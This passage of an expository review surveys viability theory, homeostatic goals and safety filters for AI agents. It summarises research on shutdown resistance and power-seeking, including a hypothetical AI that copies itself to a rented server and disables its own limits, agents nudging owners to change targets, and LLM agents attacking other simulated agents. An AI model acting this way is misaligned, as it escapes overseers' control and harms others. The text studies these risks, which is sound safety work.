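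With this algorithm, both the agent's shortfall in survival and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero as the period T gets longer. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the shortfall shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the share of questions as T^(−1/(4n+2)). In Plaut and colleagues' later paper, published in 2025, both bounds shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is considerably faster for the share of questions. The table shows how many times longer the period has to be to cut each bound to a tenth, ignoring logarithms.

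| Numbers describing a situation | Shortfall, 2024 | Share of questions, 2024 | Both, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 1 million |
| 10 | 10²¹ | 10⁴² | 10²² |

These bounds guarantee little within any realistic period if an agent's situations take many numbers to describe, though the agent may do better than the bounds. The total number of questions also keeps growing, although more slowly than the number of steps. A longer period requires a stricter check of familiarity, so the agent has to choose its level of caution based on the length of the whole period.

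The guarantee requires local generalization. Without it, a single wrong guess could be fatal, and the 2024 paper proves that an agent then cannot reliably match the mentor, even when the mentor's policy is learnable. Whether the assumption holds depends partly on how the agent measures similarity. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would treat spots of 3 and 3.1 mm as very different. The agent needs to recognize when a situation is unfamiliar, but it doesn't need to know L or have a full description of every situation.

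The robot has so few states that it doesn't need to generalize. With a mentor who knows the kernel, it could ask once in each safe state and remember the answer. It would ask at most 22 questions and never break down.

### Actions that change what comes next

The 2024 paper compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of situations, and the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. It leaves open whether a similar guarantee is possible when the agent must also earn rewards and its actions can permanently change which states it can reach. Plaut and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that such a guarantee is possible, even with infinitely many states and no resets after mistakes.

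This result compares the rewards that the agent and the mentor collect when both start from the same state and follow their own paths. If the agent falls into a trap, its shortfall includes all the reward that the mentor later collects outside it. Some earlier guarantees compared the two only in the states that the agent reached. By that standard, an agent stuck in a trap where all actions are equally bad is doing as well as possible.

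The proof uses the catastrophe-avoiding algorithm unchanged. Since the agent never observes its payoffs, its behaviour can't depend on them, and the same guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use payoffs that reflect the chances of moving from one state to another. Avoiding "catastrophe" then means, roughly, that the agent's actions lead to the same states as the mentor's. The guarantee on reward is weaker than the one on survival, because the total shortfall in reward may keep growing as long as the average per step tends to zero.

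Both papers assume that the mentor can answer before the agent has to act. This is plausible for a surgeon standing beside a surgical robot, but less so for a driver who has half a second to take over a car. The mentor must also be reliable. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is safe almost all the time.

### Abstaining in unfamiliar situations

When no mentor is available, an agent may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent whose existing policy works well in familiar situations. At each step, the agent can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to the policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. A situation's unfamiliarity is its distance from a fully familiar one. The reward for committing is positive in the fully familiar situation and can change by at most L per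 unit of distance.

Many standard learning algorithms begin by trying every action at least once. Liaw and Plaut prove that always committing on the first step, as these algorithms do, can give an agent an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite.

Caution doesn't always help either. Suppose an agent will face 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. In one possible world, committing always gives a reward of 1, so an agent that never commits misses out on 1,000 in total. In another, committing gives a reward of −999, so a single attempt loses about as much. The agent can't tell which world it is in without committing. Liaw and Plaut prove that in such cases no algorithm can guarantee an average shortfall that tends to zero.

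Their own algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops committing wherever the evidence shows doing so is harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more steps ahead. If the situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average shortfall against the best possible choices tends to zero, though more slowly if very unfamiliar situations are common.

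The bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose each dimension runs from 0 to 1 and the agent needs experience in every cell of width 0.1. In one dimension there are 10 cells, but in ten dimensions there are 10 billion. The agent learns nothing by abstaining in a cell, because it never sees what would have happened if it had committed. An agent that asks a mentor instead gains information each time it is cautious.

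The algorithm also limits the size of mistakes but doesn't rule them out. Inside the trusted region, the agent may still lose up to L times the region's radius in one step and then continue. If the agent can die, the designer would have to express death as a finite loss, which brings back the problem of choosing a penalty.

Abstaining must also be safe, which is an assumption of the model. The robot can safely do nothing at its charger, but at position 3 with 3 units of charge, standing still is fatal. To rely on abstention, the robot would have to treat going home as its default action and set out only when it was sure it could get back. That requires knowing the kernel or having a cautious estimate of it.

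## Homeostatic goals as a design for AI systems

An agent can limit the harm it does by abstaining in unfamiliar situations. Another approach is to give it goals that it can finish. Roland Pihlakas, an independent AI safety researcher in Estonia, has argued since 2017 that AI systems should have homeostatic goals, each with a target value, instead of quantities to maximize. These goals need not concern the agent's own condition. One could set a target for the number of paperclips it has made, and another could set a target of zero for the number of people it has harmed.

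Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, contrasts this design with the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that makes as many paperclips as possible at the expense of everything else. A simple reward for a homeostatic agent would be

Reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the weight of goal i. This is the per-step penalty from the theory of homeostatic reward, with a squared drive. Pihlakas expects an agent with such goals to be moderate and easy to interrupt.

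### Too much is as bad as too little

In biology, an excess usually harms what the organism was pursuing. An animal eats to stay healthy, for example, but overeating makes it ill. A homeostatic agent with a target of 100 paperclips likewise loses as much by making 110 as by making 90. Pihlakas considers this design stricter than "mild optimization" because the agent actively avoids excess.

However, an agent with a target still maximizes its closeness to that target, and it can always try to get closer. Squaring the deviation leaves little incentive to do so when the deviation is small, since a deviation of 0.1 gives a penalty of only 0.01. A designer can remove even that incentive by applying no penalty within a band around the target.

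Uncertainty is harder to deal with. For one goal with a weight of 1,

expected penalty = (target − average)² + variance

so an agent that is on target on average can still gain by making the outcome more certain. Suppose there are 100 paperclips in a bin and a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will steal them all. The expected penalty is 0.001 × 100² = 10, the same as for being about 3.2 paperclips short for certain. The agent therefore has more reason to guard the bin than to replace three missing paperclips. A band without penalties doesn't help, because a theft would take the agent far outside it.

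Pihlakas notes that an AI with a very strong safety goal might spend all the resources it could get on checking that it had never caused harm. The proposed remedy is to give safety checks diminishing returns too, so that the agent eventually turns to other things. But safety then no longer has strict priority. Pihlakas suggests that a rule such as not killing people might need to be a hard constraint or have strict priority, but warns that strict priority can cause extreme losses in lower-ranked goals.

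### Several goals at once

An agent that adds up its rewards may pursue whichever goal is easiest and neglect the rest, but eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink. Penalizing the squared deviation of each variable from its target gives the agent a reason to attend to the one that is furthest off, although a low total penalty can still include one lethal shortage.

Squaring can also keep the agent working on a hopeless goal. If one goal is 50 units from its target and another is 5 units away, one unit of progress reduces the squared deviation by 99 on the first and by 9 on the second. The agent will keep working on the first unless progress there takes more than 11 times as much effort. Pihlakas accepts that an agent must sometimes abandon such a goal, but gives no rule for when. An agent that always attends to its largest deviation may also spend most of its time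 walking between food and water.

Some useful goals, such as making money, have no natural target. Pihlakas proposes giving these goals rewards with diminishing returns, as economists often assume. With a logarithmic reward, for example, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. The logarithm has no upper limit, so enough money could still outweigh any finite penalty. But to offset a penalty of 25, an agent rewarded with the natural logarithm of its wealth would have to multiply that wealth by about 72 billion, while an agent that earned a reward of 1 per unit of money would need only 25 more units.

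### Little reason for extreme action

An agent that has met all its targets can stop acting. For example, if its target is 100 paperclips, it has no reason to turn the rest of the world into paperclips once it has made them. Pihlakas argues that even if such an agent did something very harmful to individuals, it would be less likely to affect whole nations.

A limited target works best for a task that ends. An agent told to deliver 100 paperclips is finished once it delivers them, but one told to keep 100 paperclips in the bin must guard against theft and rust for as long as the goal lasts. Homeostasis is ongoing in the same way, since hunger returns after every meal. An agent that expects shortages may also have a reason to stockpile, as the simulated foragers did.

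Another objection, from a commenter under Pihlakas's post, is that mildly optimizing agents tend to turn themselves into strong optimizers or build one. In the commenter's example, an AI's goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, but it is also lazy, in that every thought and action is slightly unpleasant to it. It won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty. But it could rent a server, copy its own program and disable the part that makes it lazy. The copy would keep working to raise the probability of success from 99.99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent and beyond. Having other goals wouldn't prevent this, because the AI could pursue them while the copy built the fortress.

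If failure means losing all 100 paperclips, that increase in probability lowers the expected squared penalty by 0.99. The agent gains by making the helper whenever doing so adds less than 0.99 in other penalties.

Pihlakas replied that homeostasis is necessary for a safe agent but not sufficient. Pihlakas also rejected the assumption that a helper has no downside for the main agent, since the main agent would be accountable for whatever its helper did. A properly built helper would have several bounded goals of its own and would respect those of the main agent. Pihlakas also argued that people normally order paperclips to take them away, so nobody needs exactly 100 of them to stay in a bin forever.

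The reply is convincing when the helper would disturb something that the main agent's targets cover. If the fortress used up the agent's electricity, for example, the agent would lose reward. But harm outside those targets doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and accountability deters the agent only if punishment would affect one of its targets. The main agent's reward doesn't imply that a helper should have bounded goals, so the designer has to impose that requirement. The objection therefore still applies to any agent that can build a powerful helper. Another commenter supported the design for AI systems of roughly human ability that cannot make large numbers of copies of themselves, and the objection is weaker for those systems.

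### Easier to interrupt

A maximizer can lose an unlimited amount of future reward if it is shut down, while a homeostatic agent close to its targets has less to gain by continuing. Pihlakas adds that such an agent should expect people to change its targets, which makes long-range plans less useful. Its goals could also include being agreeable and not harming its operators, though it could still offer honest counterarguments.

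Whether the agent accepts a new target depends on how it scores the change. Suppose it has 100 paperclips, as its target requires, and its owner wants to lower the target to 50. If the agent scores the change by the old target, having 50 paperclips would bring a penalty of 50² = 2,500, so it has a reason to prevent the change. If it always scores by the current target, it has no reason to defend the old one, but it can gain by persuading its owner to choose targets it already meets. Pihlakas wants agents neither to resist changes nor to induce them, and acknowledges that the details still need to be worked out and tested. An agent that must keep its variables near their targets indefinitely may also have a reason to avoid being switched off.

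### Tests in small simulated worlds

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents eight main benchmarks, and a simpler one for comparison, to test whether agents can learn homeostatic goals. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid that may contain food, water, coins, predators or another agent. In the homeostatic worlds, it loses points when its level of food or water is too low or too high.

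The latest version, from November 2025, reports results for three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three neural network designs. Each combination had 100 trials, and each trial had about a million training steps followed by 100 test episodes of 400 steps. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, had only one trial in each world, for budget reasons. It received text descriptions of its surroundings and could learn only from the record of earlier steps. Pihlakas also tested an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules.

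The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes. "Best trained agent" is the highest score among the nine combinations of algorithm and network, and the combination with the highest score is not always the same.

| World | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, no upper limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with predators | −3.81 | 19.16 | −67.25 | 18.19 |
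| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water homeostasis | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, with gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| One shared source of food | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The trained agents did very well when more food was always better. When food had a target range, none did noticeably better than random moves, although the hand-written rules show that the task was possible. Even with a fixed layout, the best trained agent scored only −72.91 on food homeostasis.

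These low scores may reflect agents failing to eat or drink, rather than eating too much. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that with two. Two versions of A2C averaged the same two scores when the layout was fixed. Agents that never ate or drank would produce this pattern.

The trained agents may also have failed more because of how they were trained than because of homeostatic goals in general. These worlds penalize deviation at every step, whereas the agents trained by Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues learned better when rewarded for reducing drive.

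In the world with shared food, only one of two agents can eat at a time, and an agent earns points for letting the other eat. GPT-4o mini did far better than the trained agents, but this result comes from a single trial and is weak evidence. Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. In some experiments with DQN, Pihlakas saw agents perform notably well in 95 per cent of trials and fail badly in the other 5 per cent.

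### When language models ran away

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the grid and had language models reply only with numbers. They tested GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, both released in 2024. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model saw the current levels, its latest rewards and the full history of the run, then chose how much to consume.

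In the homeostatic tasks, each level also changed at random. The model received a reward of 1 for each unit it consumed. If a level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 for every unit of deviation. It could consume any amount but could not lower a level, so after an excess it had to wait for the random changes to bring the level down.

Both models largely succeeded with one need. With two independent needs, both often began well and then let one level climb far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both needs under control for 41 steps, then kept consuming for the second need when it already had enough, and that level ended 227 units above its target. In another run, from step 31 the model consumed 15 units for the second need, then 20, then 25, and so on with a few interruptions up to 325. The level ended 10,978 units too high. By then the model was receiving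 a reward of 325 for a step's consumption and a penalty of more than 100,000 for the excess, yet it kept the first need close to its target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates, but the runs they print show runaway consumption in at least three of GPT-4o mini's ten runs with two needs. Some runs on the benchmarks succeeded to the end. But Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models that started to run away usually did not recover.

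Another task had two goals without upper limits. The model could harvest 10 units per step in total, with diminishing returns for each goal and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first goal from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An even split would have earned about a third more from harvesting, and the penalties for imbalance came to more than 21,000. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their results, but some runs still failed, including one in which GPT-4o mini abandoned one goal after five steps.

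Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own recent actions, fall back on a habit of maximizing, or reflect training that simply added different rewards together. They also suggest that long repetition may change the models' internal state. In the run that reached 325 units, copying seems more likely than maximizing. There was no limit on requests, so a model trying to consume as much as possible could have asked for a million units at once, but GPT-4o mini raised its request by five each time, as if continuing a number sequence. One could test this explanation by withholding the history, which the task does not require.

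These results are weak evidence against homeostatic goals as a design, because the two models had not been trained on these rewards and their instructions were to "optimise for the best rewards". The experiment does show that describing a bounded goal to a model and reporting the penalties may not be enough to make it behave moderately. More capable models might not make the same mistakes, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that models trained to reason at length could be particularly prone to repeating themselves.

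### Moderation without the risk of death

The homeostatic tests measure moderation rather than survival, because every run continued to the end however extreme the levels became. If an excess of 100 units had been fatal, GPT-4o mini would have died in all three printed runaway runs. However, its instructions did not mention death, and it might have behaved differently if there had been a lethal limit. The language models' two needs also did not compete for resources, so satisfying one could never make it impossible to satisfy the other.

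An excess could still be practically irreversible. In the task with one need, the random changes lower the level by an average of 1 unit per step. At that rate, the agent would have to consume nothing for about 11,000 steps to eliminate the excess of 10,978 units.

The closest thing to a survival test is the grid world with renewable food, where food never grows back once the agent has eaten all of it. An agent that moved at random got the highest score, 9.04. The best of the trained agents scored 4.67, GPT-4o mini 1.05 and the hand-written rules 0.64. Pihlakas explains that the random agent takes a while to find food, which gives the food time to spread. But the score counts only the food an agent eats, so it doesn't measure how often agents destroyed their own supply.

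In the language models' version, the instructions warned that potatoes would stop growing if the model harvested them all, but in fact at least one always grew back. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much to get the best long-term yield but never used up the supply. GPT-4o mini harvested too cautiously. In one run, it settled into a cycle of harvesting 2, 3 and 4 potatoes, even after the supply reached its maximum of 20, when it could have taken 5 at every step without reducing the supply.

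## Whose survival the formalism should protect

A designer can choose any set point or constraint set, including one that describes paperclips or people rather than the agent itself. But both theories took organisms as their model, and organisms regulate their own temperature and find their own food. Most of the simulated agents built on these theories likewise protect their own energy level. Some researchers think nothing can matter to an AI unless it has a condition of its own to maintain. The main objection to giving an AI its own survival to protect is that it would then have a reason to resist being switched off.

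### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, start from the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which leaves open whose goals they are. An organism's goals are clearly its own, because it must keep its body in a condition compatible with life. In animals with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing and help to guide behaviour. Man and Damasio infer that a machine with something like homeostasis might acquire its own motivation and a new way of evaluating what it does. They propose using soft robotics, which relies on flexible materials, to build such machines, and expect the machines to have equivalents of feelings and to work better in varied environments. The Genetic Literacy Project quotes their hope that a robot's basic values would be "organically discovered,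 rather than being extrinsically designed".

The step from regulating something to caring about it is hard to justify. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) points out that a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, and asks how having a low battery differs from feeling bad about it. One functional difference is vulnerability, which Yoshida and Man define as a loop in which an agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. A vacuum cleaner that steers equally well on a full and a nearly empty battery lacks that loop. Adding the loop would change how the machine has to behave, but would not by itself show that it feels anything.

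Damasio also co-authored a more formal version of the argument, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines an agent as mortal if it can enter a state from which it cannot recover and nobody will reset it. The agent loses its "integrity" once it can no longer avoid such a state, at which point it is doomed in the terms of viability theory. Its "health" is its chance of keeping its integrity over some period, much like the survival probability in stochastic viability theory.

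Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a mortal agent can best protect itself over the long term by keeping many future options open and under its control, which they call empowerment. Other agents affect which options stay open, so helping them can protect the agent's own future. An agent may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. The argument is theoretical, though they outline a reinforcement learning framework for examining it.

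This route to care works best when the one being cared for is useful to the agent. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention care of the elderly as an application, but a frail resident may do little to expand a robot's options. A robot that helped people only to protect its own future could therefore have little reason to help the people who most need help.

### The interoceptive machine

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, makes a more modest proposal. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state. In a machine, the internal variables might include available energy, heat, strain on the motors and uncertainty, each with an acceptable range. The reward is

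r = r_task − λc

where r_task is the reward for the task, c is a cost that rises as the variables leave their ranges, and λ is a weight. One module keeps the variables in range, another predicts future threats to them, and a third explores. Candia-Rivera does not claim that such a machine would have anything at stake in the way a living being does.

Candia-Rivera suggests that this reward may prevent task success from making up for severe internal instability. But with a finite weight and cost, a large enough task reward can still outweigh the instability. Although Candia-Rivera describes the internal limits as hard constraints, the rule for combining the modules has the same weakness, because it adds up their scores using weights that change with circumstances. With weights of 0.8 for stability, 0.1 for predicted threats and 0.1 for exploration, an action that scores −1, 0 and 20 totals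 1.2 and beats a safe action that scores 0 on all three. Stability has priority only if its weight rises to 1 in time, or if a separate filter enforces the limits.

The proposal leads to testable predictions. Candia-Rivera expects the full system to do better than versions with one or two modules removed when a task combines sudden disturbances, changing conditions and exploration that carries a penalty. A related project, described in AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* (2026), has built a simulated world for tests of this kind, where agents must regulate food, water, temperature and damage while avoiding predators. Some tests make the agent choose between resources or risk damage to get one. The researchers warn against treating such regulation as evidence of consciousness.

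Experiments have shown that some homeostatic agents can learn to regulate internal variables. So far, only arguments, not experiments, support the claims that this regulation would give a machine meaning or make it care about others.

### The reason to stay switched on

Suppose a designer uses viability theory to protect an AI and counts being switched off as failure. If people can switch the AI off whenever they like, shutdown is a disturbance that the AI cannot prevent. The guaranteed kernel then contains only states in which nobody can switch it off, so to satisfy the constraint the AI must avoid ordinary human control.

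Homeostatic reward gives a weaker reason to resist, because it contains no separate penalty for dying. For the robot at its charger, staying on forever and shutting down are both worth 0. At position 3 with 3 units of charge, getting home is worth 5.15 and shutting down immediately is worth 0, so the robot has a reason to delay shutdown until it has recharged. But if the designer discourages death with a bonus of 0.1 for every step the robot survives, staying on at the charger is worth 1 when γ is 0.9. The robot then has a reason to accept any loss of reward below 1 to prevent shutdown.

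An agent that protects itself also has a reason to gather resources. If each of the robot's moves has a 10 per cent chance of slipping, its chance of getting home from position 3 is 0.729 with 3 units of charge, 0.991 with 5 and 0.9998 with 7. More charge always helps a little, so an agent that gives its own survival strict priority always has a reason to gather more. Christov-Moore and colleagues similarly derive a drive to control the future from the need to stay alive.

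Man and Damasio considered whether a self-preserving machine might turn against people. According to ScienceAlert, they argue that robots will get better at empathy as they get better at feeling. That prediction depends on how empathy arises, which Man later studied with Yoshida.

### The theorem on optimal policies and power

An agent doesn't need a survival goal to have a reason to avoid shutdown, because staying on helps with many other goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this idea precise. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions:

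Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in it now, which the agent can no longer affect. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Shutdown, which leads only to itself, has a power of 0.5. If the agent can move from a state to any of ten states in one step and then stay there, the original state has a power of about 0.91.

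The result about shutdown covers agents with finitely many states and actions that maximize their average reward over an endless future. The agent must be able to settle permanently in shutdown, and there must be at least one other state where it could settle instead. If the rewards of any reward function are reassigned among the states in every possible way, the versions that favour ending up in shutdown never outnumber those that favour ending up elsewhere. If the agent has at least two other states to settle in, the versions that favour shutdown are fewer for some reward functions.

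For example, suppose an agent must settle in one of ten states, including shutdown, each with a different reward. If the same ten rewards are reassigned to the states in every possible way, each state has the highest reward in a tenth of the assignments, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in 90 per cent of them.

This 90 per cent is not the probability that a real AI will resist shutdown. It gives every reassignment equal weight, but designers choose rewards for a purpose, and an agent whose highest reward is for shutdown will shut down. The result also depends on the assumption of average reward, under which a single prize does not change the average. With γ at 0.9 and a prize of 10, the robot's optimal policy is to fetch the prize and run flat. Turner and colleagues also prove a version for any discount factor, but it requires the futures available after one action to include a copy of all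 those available after the other.

The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which trained systems rarely reach. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this line of work and Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 analysis of goals that agents learn in training, but leaves open whether today's most capable systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

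If staying on is useful for most goals, an agent without a survival goal can still have a reason to resist shutdown. But unlike an agent whose goal is survival, it loses that reason when shutdown would serve its goal better. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes the resistance to shutdown that researchers have seen in adversarial tests to the pursuit of goals, not to a survival instinct.

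### Language models that needed energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight language models in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model of agents competing for resources. On a 30 by 30 grid, an agent used 2 units of energy to take a step and 1 to stand still. Finding an energy source gave it 50 units, and it died if it ran out. Agents could share energy, reproduce or attack. Masumori and Ikegami did not instruct the agents to survive, but told them that agents without energy die and that killing another agent would yield its energy.

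When energy was plentiful, agents using GPT-4.1 mini largely stopped moving once they had enough energy and the population had reached its limit. Agents using GPT-4o kept exploring. In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. Masumori and Ikegami repeated this test, adding one sentence to tell the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

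In another experiment, they told a single agent to collect treasure to the north, either by a safe route or through poison that the instructions called deadly. The table shows the results as counts because the published percentages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials per condition.

| Model | Attacked, no energy available | The same, described as a game | Went for treasure, safe route | Went for treasure, poison |
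|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Three of the eight models attacked, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in five of six trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and always went for the treasure.

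Masumori and Ikegami also interpret GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one as a sign that its aggression reflected a real survival instinct, which a game did not trigger. The samples are too small to be sure the drop was real. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about 8 per cent of the time. A real drop would also fit a simpler explanation, that the model continues whatever kind of story its instructions suggest. They themselves trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in the human writing the models learned from.

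Avoiding the poison is also weak evidence of an instinct, because a request for the treasure plausibly implies that the agent should survive the trip. In the test without energy sources, both agents would die whatever they did, although neither could see enough of the grid to tell. Taking the other agent's 20 units could only extend an agent's life from about 20 steps to about 40.

The experiment shows that some models from 2024 and 2025 would kill another simulated agent, or abandon a task, when their instructions mentioned death and gave them the opportunity. Nobody in the simulation tried to switch the agents off, so the experiment didn't test whether they would resist.

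### Counting shutdown as a safe state

A designer can weaken the objection by defining the constraint set over states of the world and counting shutdown as acceptable. The mathematics allows this. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) computes a guaranteed kernel from a test, supplied by the modeller, of which states are "safe", and that test can cover more than survival. In some of the paper's examples, a state is safe only if an internal component is also free of noise.

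Suppose the robot on the line can switch itself off at any position without using charge. If being off counts as failure, its kernel still has 22 states. If being off is acceptable everywhere, all 49 states are viable, including the one at position 4 with the prize and 2 units of charge left. The robot can switch itself off there and wait for its owner to collect it and the prize.

Shutdown can endanger people, though. A robot carrying a patient downstairs should not go limp, so the constraint set should accept shutdown only where stopping harms nobody. If people may press the switch at any moment, the robot can strictly guarantee this only by never carrying anyone on the stairs. Designers could relax the guarantee by allowing a few seconds for a controlled stop, but then the robot would stay on briefly after somebody told it to stop.

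If shutdown counts as safe, the constraint no longer gives the robot a reason to resist it, but the reward still can. A robot that earns 1 for every working step, with γ = 0.9, loses up to 10 in future reward if it is shut down permanently. To address this, the designer can classify any state in which people can no longer switch the robot off as a failure. A safety filter would then block actions that lead to such a state, but only if its model predicts that they do. Penalties on side effects don't require the designer to specify these failures, but they can miss interference with an off switch. For tool-using agents, a halt action can play the role of shutdown.

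An agent under such a constraint can still look after itself when its work requires it. The press release on interoceptive AI gives the example of a planetary rover that suspends an operation when its battery or temperature reaches an unsafe level, because it has to keep working to complete its mission. A constraint set over the world would permit this, but it would also let engineers end the mission by crashing the rover, which a constraint set protecting the rover itself would rule out.

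### Coupling the agent to somebody else

Another reply to the objection is to make the agent's drive depend on somebody else's condition. In the food-sharing experiment by Yoshida and Man, the feeding agent kept its partner alive for long only when half of the partner's drive counted towards its own. Observing the partner's state without this coupling was not enough. If an agent's reward depends only on its own energy, knowing that its partner is hungry gives it no reason to feed it. The result counts against the idea that a self-regulating machine will become caring simply by getting better at recognizing what others feel.

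In a version on a small grid, the feeding agent had to carry food to its partner and work out the partner's state from its expression, a set of five numbers that depended on the partner's energy. It could learn to do this from how its own expression varied with its own energy. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived, over 20 training runs.

| Feeding agent | Trained to interpret expressions | Not trained |
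|---|---|---|
| Observes the partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Observes an estimate of the partner's state | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled to the estimate | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled, and observes the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupled, and observes the estimate | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats starves after about 333 steps, so the agents that only observed probably fed it very little. Coupled agents kept it alive far longer, though those that could not observe it fed it whether or not it was hungry. Even agents that estimated the partner's state in an untrained, random way did better if they were coupled, which Yoshida and Man had not expected and could not fully explain.

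They also tested two agents that could both move around an open field. Each occasionally had an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. The agents learned to bring food to an injured partner only when they were coupled.

The coupling weight determines how much the agent will give up for its partner. Suppose the agent holds one portion of food, worth 0.1 units of energy, and considers only the immediate reward. If the agent is 0.4 units short of energy, it will feed the partner only if the partner is more than 0.75 units short. If the agent is 0.55 units short, that threshold rises to 1.05, but the partner dies at 1, so the agent will keep the food. A higher weight would protect the partner better, and removing the agent's own drive would make the agent's energy matter only as a means of helping.

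Coupling an AI to a person is harder than coupling Yoshida and Man's agents to each other. Those agents shared the same link between internal state and expression, and the partner could not hide or fake its condition. An AI cannot assume that its own internal states resemble a person's. If it relies on visible distress, it may learn to suppress the signs instead of relieving the cause. It may also override the person's wishes, for instance by pressing food on someone who has chosen to fast.

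Coupling also does not by itself make an agent willing to shut down. If a person relies on the agent, and the agent's reward depends on what happens to that person after shutdown, the agent has another reason to stay on. A designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown would still have to include that requirement in the constraint set.

### Who decides what counts as failure

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) argues that an artificial system would need internal regulation with something at stake, continuity over time and a model of itself before it could have a character. Zare adds that such a system could still organize itself around indefensible ends. Similarly, a designer can correctly compute a kernel for a constraint set that protects the wrong thing.

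Protecting people also means choosing whose wishes to follow. A care robot could keep a resident's temperature and fluid intake within limits, but the resident, the family and the care home might disagree about those limits, about whether the resident may refuse water, and about who may switch the robot off.

Such disagreements can leave no viable state. Suppose the robot's owner insists that its battery must never run flat, and a neighbour who dislikes the charger's hum insists that the robot must never be at the charger. The robot can satisfy the owner by staying at the charger, or the neighbour by staying away and letting its battery run flat. If it has to stay on, it cannot satisfy both, and the deletion algorithm removes every state within six passes. Somebody still has to decide whether the neighbour should put up with the hum, the owner should accept a flat battery, or the robot may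 switch itself off.

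## Viability methods applied to language-model agents

A safety filter can enforce a chosen constraint set without changing the agent itself. This suits language models, because developers replace them often and cannot predict everything they will do. But engineers developed safety filters mainly for robots and vehicles, whose motion follows known equations. A language-model agent acts through tool calls, such as reading a file or making a payment, and nobody has equations that predict the effects of those calls.

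### How a safety filter works

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* takes its description of safety filters from *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023). A monitor checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy can always keep the system safe, and an intervention rule determines what replaces a rejected action. If the system starts in a set of states that the fallback can keep it in, and the filter rejects every action that fails the check, the system stays safe whatever the agent proposes.

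The simplest intervention rule allows every action until one would take the system out of the kernel, then switches to the fallback. This restricts the agent as little as possible, but an agent that keeps heading for the kernel's edge can make the system jerk back and forth.

A control barrier function gives a smoother rule. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive throughout a safe set and negative outside it. In every state of the set, some control must satisfy

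rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

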